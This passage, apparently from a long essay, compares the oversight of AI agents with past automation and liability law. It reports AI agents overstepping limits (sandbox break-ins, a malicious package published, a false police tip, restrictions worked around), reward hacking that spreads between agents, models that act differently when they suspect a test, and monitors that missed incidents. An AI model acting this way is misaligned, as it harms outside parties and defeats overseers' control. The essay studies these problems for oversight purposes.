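One objection to the experiment is that Anthropic tested people on bad questions, and that they may do much better if asked rarely and only about decisions that matter. Anthropic argued similarly in February that good oversight means being able to intervene at the right time and does not require approval of every action. The Decoder reports that the company advised policymakers against making such approval compulsory. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from this policy, but the advice also fits the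 vigilance research. If a checker removes most of the harmless prompts, a larger share of the rest will be dangerous, so a reviewer's suspicions will more often be right.

An independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) complicates the reply. Yan recruited people from outside the software industry and analysed data from 113 of them. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions during a day of travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The prompts described each action in plain language.

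| Arrangement | People | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model approves some actions and refers the rest to the user | 44 | 10 | 53.9% |
| The user sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 35 | 10.9 | about 40% |

Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not help people block more unrequested actions. They blocked slightly fewer, though the difference could be chance. But the study took about 11 minutes, so nobody had time to become as worn down as Anthropic's testers were after 50 prompts. This makes it a weak test of whether fewer prompts would help over a working day.

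People did far better here than in Anthropic's experiment, though they were not programmers. Plain descriptions may have helped, and so may the frequency of bad actions (seven in 18), but neither study can separate these causes. The standard of success also differs, because some participants may have welcomed an action they hadn't requested. When asked about every action, 88 percent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 percent let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

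In the second arrangement, the model identified all seven unrequested actions and referred them to people, who approved 46 percent of them. If the model had instead blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all seven, along with three actions that the task required.

Writing rules in advance worked worst, mainly because people avoided deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about as a result. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how much control people have.

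A deployer could try to keep reviewers alert by mixing harmless test prompts with the real ones. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people who trained with frequent signals did better later, even when signals became rare. But Bainbridge warned that if a company artificially increased a computer's failures, operators would stop trusting it. Test prompts would therefore be safer if reviewers knew that some prompts were tests and soon received feedback on how they had done. Feedback was also one of the few things that helped Mackworth's observers.

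The best test of the reply would be to put one harmful step into a plan and count how many users notice it. Until someone does this, the 39 percent rejection rate is evidence that people take an interest in plans, but not that they catch dangerous ones.

Reading a plan also can't reveal what an agent will do when something goes wrong halfway through. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The checker blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

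## Tests, audits and incident reports on AI agents

People who approve an agent's actions one at a time miss most of the dangerous ones, so much of the checking has to happen before the agent starts work or afterwards, using the records it leaves. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Inspectors, alarms and accident investigators play similar roles for elevators.

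An inspector can judge an elevator's safety from a yearly visit because the elevator works the same whether or not an inspector is present, changes slowly and mostly fails in known ways. All three are less true of AI agents.

### Tests that an agent may recognise

The institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that recent models often suspect they are being tested. An agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test will pass, so passing is weaker evidence of how an agent behaves in ordinary work than of how a door switch does.

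A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse than it ordinarily would. When Anthropic put two of its newer models into a simulated copy of a real incident, they took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might not have taken those actions on a real system, and Anthropic is cautious about generalising from the result.

The nearest equivalent of an unannounced elevator inspection is to read the records of real work that nobody staged as a test.

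### Models and tools that change between tests

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers 78 model releases. Its five newest entries are dated 10 to 18 November, and three of them are versions of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4. The version dated 12 November cheated in 18.6 percent of test runs and the one dated 18 November in 8.0 percent, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another with nearly the same name.

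Anthropic's models changed almost as fast. In September the company compared Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in its most serious incident, with the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. By December Gray Swan was publishing results for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

Software is in one respect easier to inspect than a steel rope, because a stored model doesn't wear. A test result stays current as long as the deployer keeps using exactly the version tested. But the agent also includes the tools, permissions and instructions around the model, which change separately. When Anthropic changed Claude Code's default in August, for example, the same model could start its next session with a different approver.

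California reinspects an elevator after any alteration. The same rule for AI agents would require a new test whenever the deployer changed an agent's model, gave the agent another tool or widened its access, which could happen several times a month. Automated tests make such frequent testing practical, but they only cover cases that somebody has already written.

### What Gray Swan's cheating rates measure

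One of those questions is whether an agent cheats. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several programming teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

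Gray Swan has run this test on 20 models. The table gives eight of the results, including the lowest and the highest.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
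| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Differences this large matter to anyone choosing a model. If the work resembled the test, a deployer who gave an agent 1,000 tasks a week would expect about eight cheats at the lowest rate and 628 at the highest. The comparison also comes from outside the companies that sell the models, whereas most public safety data come from developers' own tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

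The score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so it doesn't show whether an agent cheats only on certain tasks. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent, and so would an agent that cheated in one of every 25 runs, whatever the task. The first agent is safe to use once its owner knows which kind of task not to give it, but the second could cheat on anything.

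Repeating a scenario five times improves the estimate for that scenario but gives no information about situations outside the 25. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This is sensible, because a model trained on them could score well without behaving better elsewhere, but it prevents outsiders from judging how closely the scenarios resemble their own work.

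Other audits show how much the measured rate of cheating depends on the tasks and on who does the audit. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares several audits that used Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. NIST found cheating in 0.3 percent of its logs, and another study found it in 3.4 percent of successful attempts. Kouremetis, who works for the security company Dreadnode, audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models on 23 tasks, using three versions of the instructions. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1 percent of the passes involved cheating. The models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but only 26.1 percent of the time without cheating.

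Part of the gap between these percentages comes from their different denominators. NIST divided by all its logs, including failures, while the other two divided by successes. NIST also warned that its search could miss cases, and advised readers to treat its figures as what its current tool detected, not as an absolute claim about any model. UK AISI similarly describes the cheating rates from its automatic monitor as lower bounds.

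Dreadnode also tried telling the agents not to cheat. With the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, although four models cheated more. A written rule therefore helped, as Washington's rule about the two buttons may have helped its train operators, but it was less reliable than a door circuit.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that cheating on small tasks predicts worse behaviour when more is at stake. There is some evidence for this. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August that models which had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. A high cheating score is therefore a good reason to examine a model more closely. A low score is weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the dangerous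 situation may be one that nobody has tested.

Anthropic had that experience in 2026, much as the owners of One New York Plaza had in 1970. Its pre-release tests had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits. Anthropic has since added one and expects that other gaps remain.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

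After a model has been scored on a set of tasks, someone still has to decide whether it is safe enough to use. In August 2026 Anthropic published its own assessment, *Risk Report* (2026), which covers February to July. Part of the report concerns misalignment, a model's tendency to act in ways that its developer and users did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

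In October, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, did not inspect the models or the monitoring themselves, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing. METR made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and none to the conclusions.

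METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but Jurkovic and colleagues based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the safeguards or the training meant to make models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The risk could be low because the models are unlikely to attempt serious harm, because someone would stop them, or because they could not carry it out. The evidence that they are unlikely to attempt it depends heavily on tests that a model may recognise as tests. As for whether someone would stop them, the internal report contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

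The evidence on ability was better. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases of agents misbehaving. The most serious came close to what an agent would need to run without its developer's permission, but the agents appeared to be far from able to keep such an operation going against a determined effort to shut it down. A weakness of this kind of evidence is that a model might be more capable than it appears in tests. Anthropic lists that possibility among the limitations of its report, along with the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than it believes and that abilities change suddenly as models grow.

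A model's limited abilities are reassuring only until those abilities improve, just as the wide gaps between BART's trains made up for its braking error only until BART wanted to run them closer together. If METR is right, Anthropic needs to improve its tests and monitoring before its models become more capable, and more capable models arrive every few months. By the time METR's review appeared, Anthropic had replaced the public model at the centre of the report.

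METR has since had better access, though for work on a different subject. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. Readers cannot see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to keep confidential information from rival developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and state what kind of evidence was missing.

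METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had no undisclosed redactions that mattered to its conclusions. AI developers have a real reason for secrecy because they compete with each other. Elevator owners never had that reason, since the strength of a hoist cable is no secret. But secrecy leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. State auditors in New York checked private elevator inspectors by watching them work, but nobody has yet done this for the people who inspect AI developers. Amodei's proposal for compulsory outside testing would also need some way to check the testers.

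### Tests that reached real systems

METR's doubts about monitoring fit what Anthropic disclosed between July and October. On 30 July Anthropic reported that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking skill. In these tests, a model has to find a secret piece of information on a fictional company's computer. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, the outside company whose test environment Anthropic was using, had left them connected.

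In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used passwords from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real business that shared a name with the fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it concluded they were real.

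Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. The sandbox was supposed to act as the interlock, but it didn't block internet access. Before each run, a simple program inside the sandbox could have tried to reach a harmless outside address and cancelled the run if it got an answer.

Monitoring should have been the second line of defence. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, which left far more time to act than the eight seconds at Yokohama, and stopping a test is easy. The logs also contained signs of trouble, but nobody was watching for them.

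The search for other cases shows how hard it is to detect break-ins from records afterwards. Anthropic found the first three by reviewing 141,006 test runs, but the review missed a set of runs that also had internet access. In August, staff assembling records for METR found a fourth break-in. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried it out in January, and it had been in the company's records since then.

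Anthropic then searched 481 million records. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is encouraging, but four known cases are a weak test of the search. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, and the designers of this one already knew what the four looked like.

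Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had disclosed in July:

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that can block an action | Caught this behaviour reliably |
| Hacking safeguards on Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| The checker in Claude Code's auto mode | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards | Caught two, missed Mythos 5 |

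The last kind missed the worst incident because it relied on the model's mistaken account that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic is trying to fix this. The other results are good but hypothetical. The company had run these tests without its usual safeguards, as is standard when measuring how well a model can hack. Testers had therefore removed one layer of protection when they most needed the other to work.

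The fault also appeared outside that one contractor's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a 4 August report by the British institute that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. This time the testers had connected it deliberately. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents running on OpenAI's models also took such actions. In July, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents had left a controlled test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers.

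### The false police tip

The October disclosure involved less damage but a more worrying delay. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company described the effects as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

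In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. The tip probably did little harm because it had been marked as spam, but the police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The developer did not know that its agent had sent a false tip, whereas a person who sends one usually knows they have done so. The police had no reason to suspect an AI company. Most websites that receive messages from AI agents have nothing like the switchboard lamp that showed which line was calling. The principles for agent identity that Booth set out in October could eventually help websites tell who runs an agent, so that they know whom to contact.

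An outsider who notices a problem has no obvious place to report it. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints that people have posted in public. An AI model rated about 79 percent of them as negligible or minor and 3.4 percent (121) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The most common complaint was that an agent had done more than its user wanted.

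Nobody has verified these reports, and users are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a wasted afternoon. Nobody has counted the tasks agents completed without trouble either, so the reports can't be used to calculate an accident rate. They do show what goes wrong, which could supply scenarios for future tests. The FCC got much better data on telephone outages by requiring reports based on an outage's length and the number of customers affected. A similar threshold would be harder to write for AI agents, because those measures don't apply to incidents such as a false police tip.

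### Cheating that spreads between agents

Gray Swan's rates are for agents that work alone. Companies increasingly use agents in teams, and a November 2026 experiment suggests that a team can behave much worse than its members do individually.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94 percent cheated after they saw a teammate cheat and get the work accepted. Newsroom America, an automated news site, reports that 4 percent cheated after they saw only legitimate work.

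Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to keep an agent from cheating, and agents that had picked up cheating also cheated on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The teammate comparison is stronger evidence of copying than the network one, because the experimenter chose what each agent saw. Neighbours in a network might resemble each other for other reasons, such as having the same kind of task.

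In 1990 a fault spread between AT&T's switches because they all ran the same program, which had a bug. In these experiments, problems spread between agents without a bug, because agents normally learn from the work around them. That learning also makes a team of agents useful.

The result matters for inspection because someone who tests agents one at a time assumes that they don't affect each other. This is true of elevators but not of these agents. Suppose that 256 agents each cheat independently in 0.8 percent of tasks, the lowest rate on Gray Swan's list. The chance that at least one of them cheats when each does a single task is

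1 − (1 − 0.008)²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.87.

So even the best-behaved model would probably set a bad example somewhere in the network. How far the behavior spread would depend on which agents could see it, and a test of one agent can't measure that spread. The calculation applies a rate from one set of tasks to another, and agents in real teams may be better at catching each other's mistakes than those in Vaid's were. Even so, anyone who plans to deploy a team of agents should test them together.

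The experiments also bear on using one agent to review another. If seeing a rejected cheat influences agents nearly as badly as seeing an accepted one, a reviewer that rejects the work solves only part of the problem. Hiding the rejected work from other agents, or replacing the agents that saw it with fresh ones, might help and would be easy to try.

### Logs that investigators can re-run

Investigators can reconstruct an agent's work much more easily than a human operator's, because an agent can log every command, every result and much of the reasoning in between. They can also restart the same model from any point in the log and see what it does.

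Anthropic used both to correct its earlier account. In July it had described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they could see was a simulation. For the September assessment, researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its attack and edited the evidence it saw. When the evidence showed more clearly that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reasoning towards the answer that let it continue, and that the company should not have based such strong claims on the model's stated beliefs.

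The same method gave a different result for Opus 4.7. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, which suggests that clearer instructions would have helped. The unreleased research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it carried on in most re-runs from earlier points.

After the collision at Fort Totten, nobody could put the same operator back in the same cab a hundred times and count how often she braked. Investigators of human error usually have only one outcome and have to guess whether it was typical.

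Reviewers can also use old logs to answer questions nobody had when the work was done. NIST looked for cheating in records it had collected for other purposes, and had people confirm each case. BART's regulator ordered continuous recording in 1980 for much the same reason, although it was expensive. An agent's log costs very little to keep, and another model can review it before a person does.

Logs, written reasoning and re-runs are a strong reply to the argument that agents are harder to inspect than elevators, and they allow better investigations after an incident than the older machines did. They are less useful for preventing harm. A log doesn't stop an action, and re-running an agent doesn't recall the package that 15 systems have installed. The written reasoning is also incomplete, because models don't always write down everything that affects what they do. Re-runs, like other tests,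 may not show how a model behaves in real use. In a reconstruction of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time, but Anthropic could not be sure how any of them would behave outside a simulation.

The other limit is access, since the developer holds the logs of its own tests and outsiders see them only by agreement. For the investigation of the four break-ins, Anthropic gave METR wide access to records and allowed employees to share confidential information, at first for eight weeks. In Los Angeles, the owner of an elevator that injures someone must leave it untouched for the inspector. A deployer whose agent causes harm has no comparable general duty to preserve the log, the exact model version and the settings, even though nobody can repeat the run without all three.

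METR found that none of the agents in its collection had taken effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from their logs, even though 25 of the cases involved both overstepping and deception. Routine monitoring could therefore have caught all of them. Anthropic already had records of both the January break-in and the false tip. A deployer can avoid the same delay in finding incidents by having someone outside the team that runs the agents read a random sample of logs every day, starting with any in which an agent contacted an outside system.

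## Court decisions on who pays when no operator is present

Investigators can often work out from the logs what an AI agent did, but someone still has to pay for the damage. When operators left elevators, trains and switchboards, the devices that replaced them could not be held legally responsible for the result. Judges decided case by case who was responsible, and they had settled much of the law on elevators decades before the operators left.

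### When the operator was careless

An employer has to pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes on the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. The injured person must prove that the employee was negligent, meaning careless by the standard of reasonable care, but doesn't have to prove that the company was at fault in hiring, training or supervising its staff.

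In *Masonic Fraternity Temple Ass'n v. Collins* (1904), the Illinois Supreme Court considered a claim against the association that owned a building where an elevator passenger had died. The operator had stopped at a floor without announcing it, then started up again before the door had fully closed, and the passenger was caught between the car and the floor above. The court held that this evidence was enough for a jury to decide whether there had been negligence.

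Vicarious liability let a badly injured passenger collect damages from the operator's employer, which could afford to pay them, rather than from the operator, whose wages would not have covered much.

The operator could also help the employer's defence. In the New York case *Hubener v. Heide*, an experienced operator's testimony suggested that he had run the elevator carefully. An automatic elevator has no operator to testify. Its passengers usually know what happened to them but not why, while the owner and the maintenance company have the machinery and the records. Judges therefore had to decide how much a passenger must prove.

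### The stagecoach rule

In December 1878 a customer named Treadwell was riding the hydraulic elevator in a San Francisco store when it fell from the third floor to the basement. He said the fall broke his left leg at the ankle and permanently shortened it. A jury found for him, and the store's owners appealed to the California Supreme Court.

In *Treadwell v. Whittier* (1889), Justice Thornton held elevator owners to the same standard that American courts applied to stagecoach owners, who had to use "the utmost care and diligence of very cautious persons". Like coach passengers, people in a falling elevator could do nothing to protect themselves.

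This was still less than strict liability, a duty to pay for harm without proof of carelessness. Carriers of goods had a duty close to that. The California Supreme Court's *Gomez v. Sup. Ct* (2005) recounts that a carrier who lost a customer's property had to pay for it even if thieves had taken it. Carriers of passengers could avoid liability by showing that they had been careful enough, but Thornton made this difficult in several ways.

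Treadwell only had to show that machinery under the owners' control had broken and injured him. The owners then had to prove that they could not have prevented the accident. They blamed a flaw in a piston rod and wanted the jury to excuse them if an ordinary careful examination would have missed it. The trial judge required a stricter examination, using the "best known tests reasonably practicable", and Thornton agreed.

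The owners also could not avoid liability by showing that they had bought the elevator from a reputable manufacturer. Thornton relied on a New York case about a railway car with a hidden flaw in its axle. The railway had to pay even though it could not have found the flaw in the finished car. The manufacturer could have found it by bending the axle before attaching the wheels. In 1889 passengers had no claim against a manufacturer, because their contract was only with the carrier. If the carrier could have passed its duty to the manufacturer, neither would have been liable to the passenger.

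Owners had to adopt the equipment that experience had shown to be safest in practical use, but they did not have to try every new invention. Their duty therefore rose as better equipment became common, even if no committee revised a code.

### New York's lower standard

New York's highest court rejected this standard 12 years later. In December 1898 the secretary of an insurance company took an elevator down from a board meeting on the eighth floor. The car descended too fast and hit the bumpers at the bottom of the shaft. Iron counterweights then fell through its roof and killed him. The trial judge told the jury to hold the building's owner to the same standard as a railway, and the jury found for the man's estate.

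In *Griffen v. Manice* (1901), Judge Cullen ordered a new trial because an elevator owner owed passengers only reasonable care. He reasoned that the owner charged no direct fare, and that passengers who thought reasonable care was not enough could use the stairs. The law also required only reasonable care with boilers and electrical wiring, which could be just as dangerous. A duty of utmost care would oblige every elevator owner, even in a small building or private house, to have the most modern machinery and the most skilful operators.

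The argument about stairs was weak. Two of the seven judges dissented, arguing that owners of tall buildings could not rent them without elevators and so should have the same duty as carriers. The 1945 strike supports their view, because many office workers stayed away from work when stairs were the only way up.

The two standards may be closer in practice than they sound. Cullen accepted that a careful person takes more precautions with a more dangerous machine, just as people lock up jewellery but leave furniture unguarded.

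Illinois agreed with California in *Warren Springer v. Samuel Ford* (1901), which treated a landlord with a passenger elevator as a carrier and presumed negligence when part of the machinery broke without explanation. But most states did not follow. *Elevators and escalators* (Bove, 2017) lists California among only a handful of states that treat elevator owners as carriers.

### What an accident can prove

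Cullen's opinion also allowed the jury to infer negligence from the accident itself, which mattered more once elevators ran without operators. Lawyers call this rule *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". It applies when the defendant controlled the machine and the accident is of a kind that doesn't ordinarily happen if people take proper care.

Cullen gave the example of a railway passenger who hits the seat in front. The injury alone is not evidence of negligence, but if the passenger hit the seat because two trains collided, a jury may presume that someone was negligent.

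Whether a court infers negligence from an accident depends on how the machine usually fails. New York judges allowed the inference when a building collapsed into the street, but refused it when a flywheel burst and killed a man in a saloon across the road, because flywheels often burst for reasons nobody could discover or prevent.

A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose that a share *c* of maintenance companies are careless, and that carelessness makes an accident *r* times as likely. After an accident, the probability that the company was careless is

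*cr* / (*cr* + 1 − *c*).

If one company in ten is careless and carelessness makes an accident 20 times as likely, there is a 69 percent chance that a company that has an accident was careless. If carelessness only doubles the risk, the chance is 18 percent, and a jury deciding what is more likely than not should find for the company. Elevator doors resemble the first case because well-maintained doors rarely hit people hard. An AI agent that makes mistakes its developer can't explain or prevent is closer to the second case, like the flywheel.

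### The door that kept closing

In July 1970, Adele Rogers, 71, was getting into the automatic elevator of her Manhattan apartment building when the door began to close. She put her hand on its rubber edge, which was supposed to reopen the door at the touch of a finger. The door kept closing and knocked her down, fracturing her pelvis in two places. In the 1950s, Otis engineers had described how attendants protected passengers from being hit by closing doors.

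Otis also maintained the building's nine elevators for $1,310 a month. Its examiner checked them two or three times a week, and a supervisor inspected them once a year. The building's staff were not allowed to make repairs. If an elevator went wrong, they had to shut it down and call Otis.

A jury awarded Rogers $80,000 against the building's owner, its manager and Otis. An appeals court dismissed her claim against Otis, and the case went to New York's highest court. Judge Breitel had to decide in *Rogers v. Dorchester Associates* (1973) whether Otis was liable, whether the owner could avoid liability, and who would ultimately pay.

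Nobody could identify a specific mistake by Otis. Its examiner and a building employee both tested the door after the accident and found nothing wrong. But a neighbour testified that the door had failed to reopen many times in the previous six months, and a police officer said it had pushed him too. Breitel held that a jury could infer careless maintenance from the earlier failures and Otis's complete responsibility for maintenance. Otis's frequent visits counted against it, because its examiner had had many chances to find the fault.

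A single unexplained failure might not have been enough. In an earlier case against Otis, a man hurt himself climbing out of an elevator that had stopped between floors. A fuse had blown, but nobody showed why it blew or that it had blown before, and the court refused to infer negligence.

The owner and manager had left everything to Otis, but they were still liable to Rogers. A New York statute made the owner of an apartment building responsible for maintaining it, and the courts treated this duty as nondelegable, meaning that an owner who hired a contractor was still liable to the tenant if the contractor did the work badly. Tenants therefore did not have to know the terms of a maintenance contract or whether the contractor could pay.

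Breitel then ordered Otis to reimburse the owner and manager in full. They had not been careless, and no evidence showed that they had known about the faulty door and failed to tell Otis. The maintenance contract said that Otis would not be liable for "consequential damages" under any circumstances, but a state law prevented contractors from disclaiming liability for their own negligence in maintaining buildings.

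Breitel compared the owner to the employer of a negligent employee, since both have to pay for someone else's carelessness. In a lawsuit, the jury therefore examined the care taken by the maintenance company, Otis, instead of an operator's. Otis was also much better able to pay than an operator. The judgment came to about five years of its fees for the whole building.

A flaw in this arrangement is that it gives owners little reason to ask tenants about faults, even though there is no longer an operator required to report them promptly. The owner could recover everything partly because nobody had shown that it knew the door was faulty, although a tenant had seen the door fail repeatedly.

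### When the contract changes hands

Breitel's ruling made it easier to hold maintenance companies responsible. In *Mallor v. Wolk Properties, Inc.* (1969), a trial judge on the New York Supreme Court had refused to apply *res ipsa loquitur* to a maintenance company because it lacked exclusive control of the elevator. Breitel acknowledged that Otis did not possess or run the elevator, but found that the doctrine still applied because only Otis maintained it.

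The inference of negligence applies only to a company that was responsible at the time of the accident. In *Karian v G & L Realty, LLC*, a New York court would not infer that the maintenance company had been negligent, because its contract had ended nearly a month before the accident. A fault may well begin while one contractor is responsible and injure someone after another takes over. The owner's nondelegable duty matters most in such cases, because the owner is the one party that stays the same.

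But owners don't always remain liable. *The Elevator Company, by Contract, Had Complete Responsibility for Elevator Maintenance* (Freeman, 2021) describes a case in which a New York appeals court dismissed the claims against a building's owner and manager because their contract had given all responsibility for maintenance to the elevator company. This ruling is hard to reconcile with what Breitel wrote about apartment buildings. The court held that the elevator company owed the injured person a duty directly, so she could still sue it, but she had only one defendant to collect from.

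### Trains without drivers

Removing a train's driver changes the railway's legal position much less than its operations, because the railway was already the carrier and its duty to passengers never depended on having a person at the controls.

The closest parallel in the California cases involves a theme-park ride. In 2000 a woman rode Disneyland's Indiana Jones attraction, whose vehicles are controlled by computer. She died two months later of a brain injury that her family blamed on the ride's violent shaking. The California Supreme Court held that the company running such a ride can be a carrier with a duty of utmost care. It did not decide whether Disney had been careless.

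The court traced that duty from stagecoaches through elevators, sightseeing flights and ski lifts. Courts in Georgia and Utah had refused to apply the duty to rides, because people board a ride for thrills but expect an elevator or bus to take them somewhere uneventfully. Neither argument depends on whether a person or a computer is driving.

Automation does change how fault is proved. A passenger hurt in one of Chicago's collisions could usually blame a motorman who had followed too closely. After the Yokohama accident, a passenger would have had to trace a hidden wiring fault and work out which of three companies was to blame. Under the American rules, the passenger could have avoided most of that work. A train that leaves in the wrong direction and hits a buffer is very like Cullen's example of a collision, so a jury could presume that the railway was negligent. The railway could then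 try to recover the money from the manufacturers.

### Fire calls and telephone bills

Telephone companies usually did not have to pay for failed emergency calls, even when a human operator had been slow, because it was hard to prove what harm the delay had caused.

A customer blamed an operator's delay for letting a fire reach the two-storey part of a building, but the Texas Court of Civil Appeals (1916) called the claim too speculative. A jury would have had to assume that firefighters would have come promptly with working equipment, and that they would have had enough water pressure and no adverse wind. In Arkansas, Justice McHaney reversed a verdict for a man who said he had lost four or five minutes trying to reach an operator. The Kentucky Court of Appeals (1957) recounts an earlier ruling that, for similar reasons, overturned a $10,000 award to a lumber company.

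Judges did not all agree. In *Adams v. Carolina Telephone* (1982), the North Carolina Court of Appeals let a jury decide whether an operator had been negligent and whether an earlier call would have reduced the damage. That seems fairer, since firefighters can often estimate how far a fire would have spread in five minutes.

Automatic exchanges created new problems because a call could fail without any employee knowing. But telephone companies filed tariffs with state regulators, listing their prices and conditions of service, and these usually limited compensation for a failure to a credit on the customer's bill. Most claims therefore ended before anyone examined the cause of the failure.

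The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 77406* (1970) examined whether these limits were fair. The companies argued that regulators already limited their profits, that low prices depended on low liability, and that some failed calls were impossible to trace. The commission found some support for this. In November 1967, Pacific Telephone's customers reported trouble about 422,000 times, and the company found none in a third of those cases. No insurer offered cover for service failures, so any compensation would have had to come from the companies' revenue. California also had 22 companies with 3,000 telephones or fewer, and a judgment the size of Rogers's would have taken all of the $79,492 that the most profitable of them earned in 1966.

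The commission's examiner, Donald Jarvis, thought the liability limits went too far when a company was grossly negligent. He imagined a farmer whose telephone fails while small fires are burning nearby. An available repair crew puts off the job until the next day because it would interfere with a coffee break. If the farmer's house burned down that night because he couldn't call for help, the company would owe him only a credit under the existing rules.

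The commission adopted Jarvis's proposal to raise the limit for gross negligence to $10,000, or $2,000 for companies with revenue of $1 million or less. It kept the credit for ordinary negligence. The limits had never covered fraud or deliberate misconduct, but the companies had been letting customers believe they did. The commission ordered the companies to print the exception in every directory.

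Four years later the state's supreme court upheld the credit limit. Mona Waters, a real estate broker, sought $750,000 for repeated failures of her telephone service. In *Waters v. Pacific Telephone Co*, Justice Burke (1974) held that trial courts could not award more than the tariff allowed, because the commission had set prices with the limit in mind. Justice Mosk dissented. Under a statute, a utility that failed in its legal duties "shall be liable" for all the resulting loss, and he thought a regulator's rule could not override that. Mosk's reading of the statute was plainer, but his approach would have raised customers' telephone bills.

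### The fire at Hinsdale

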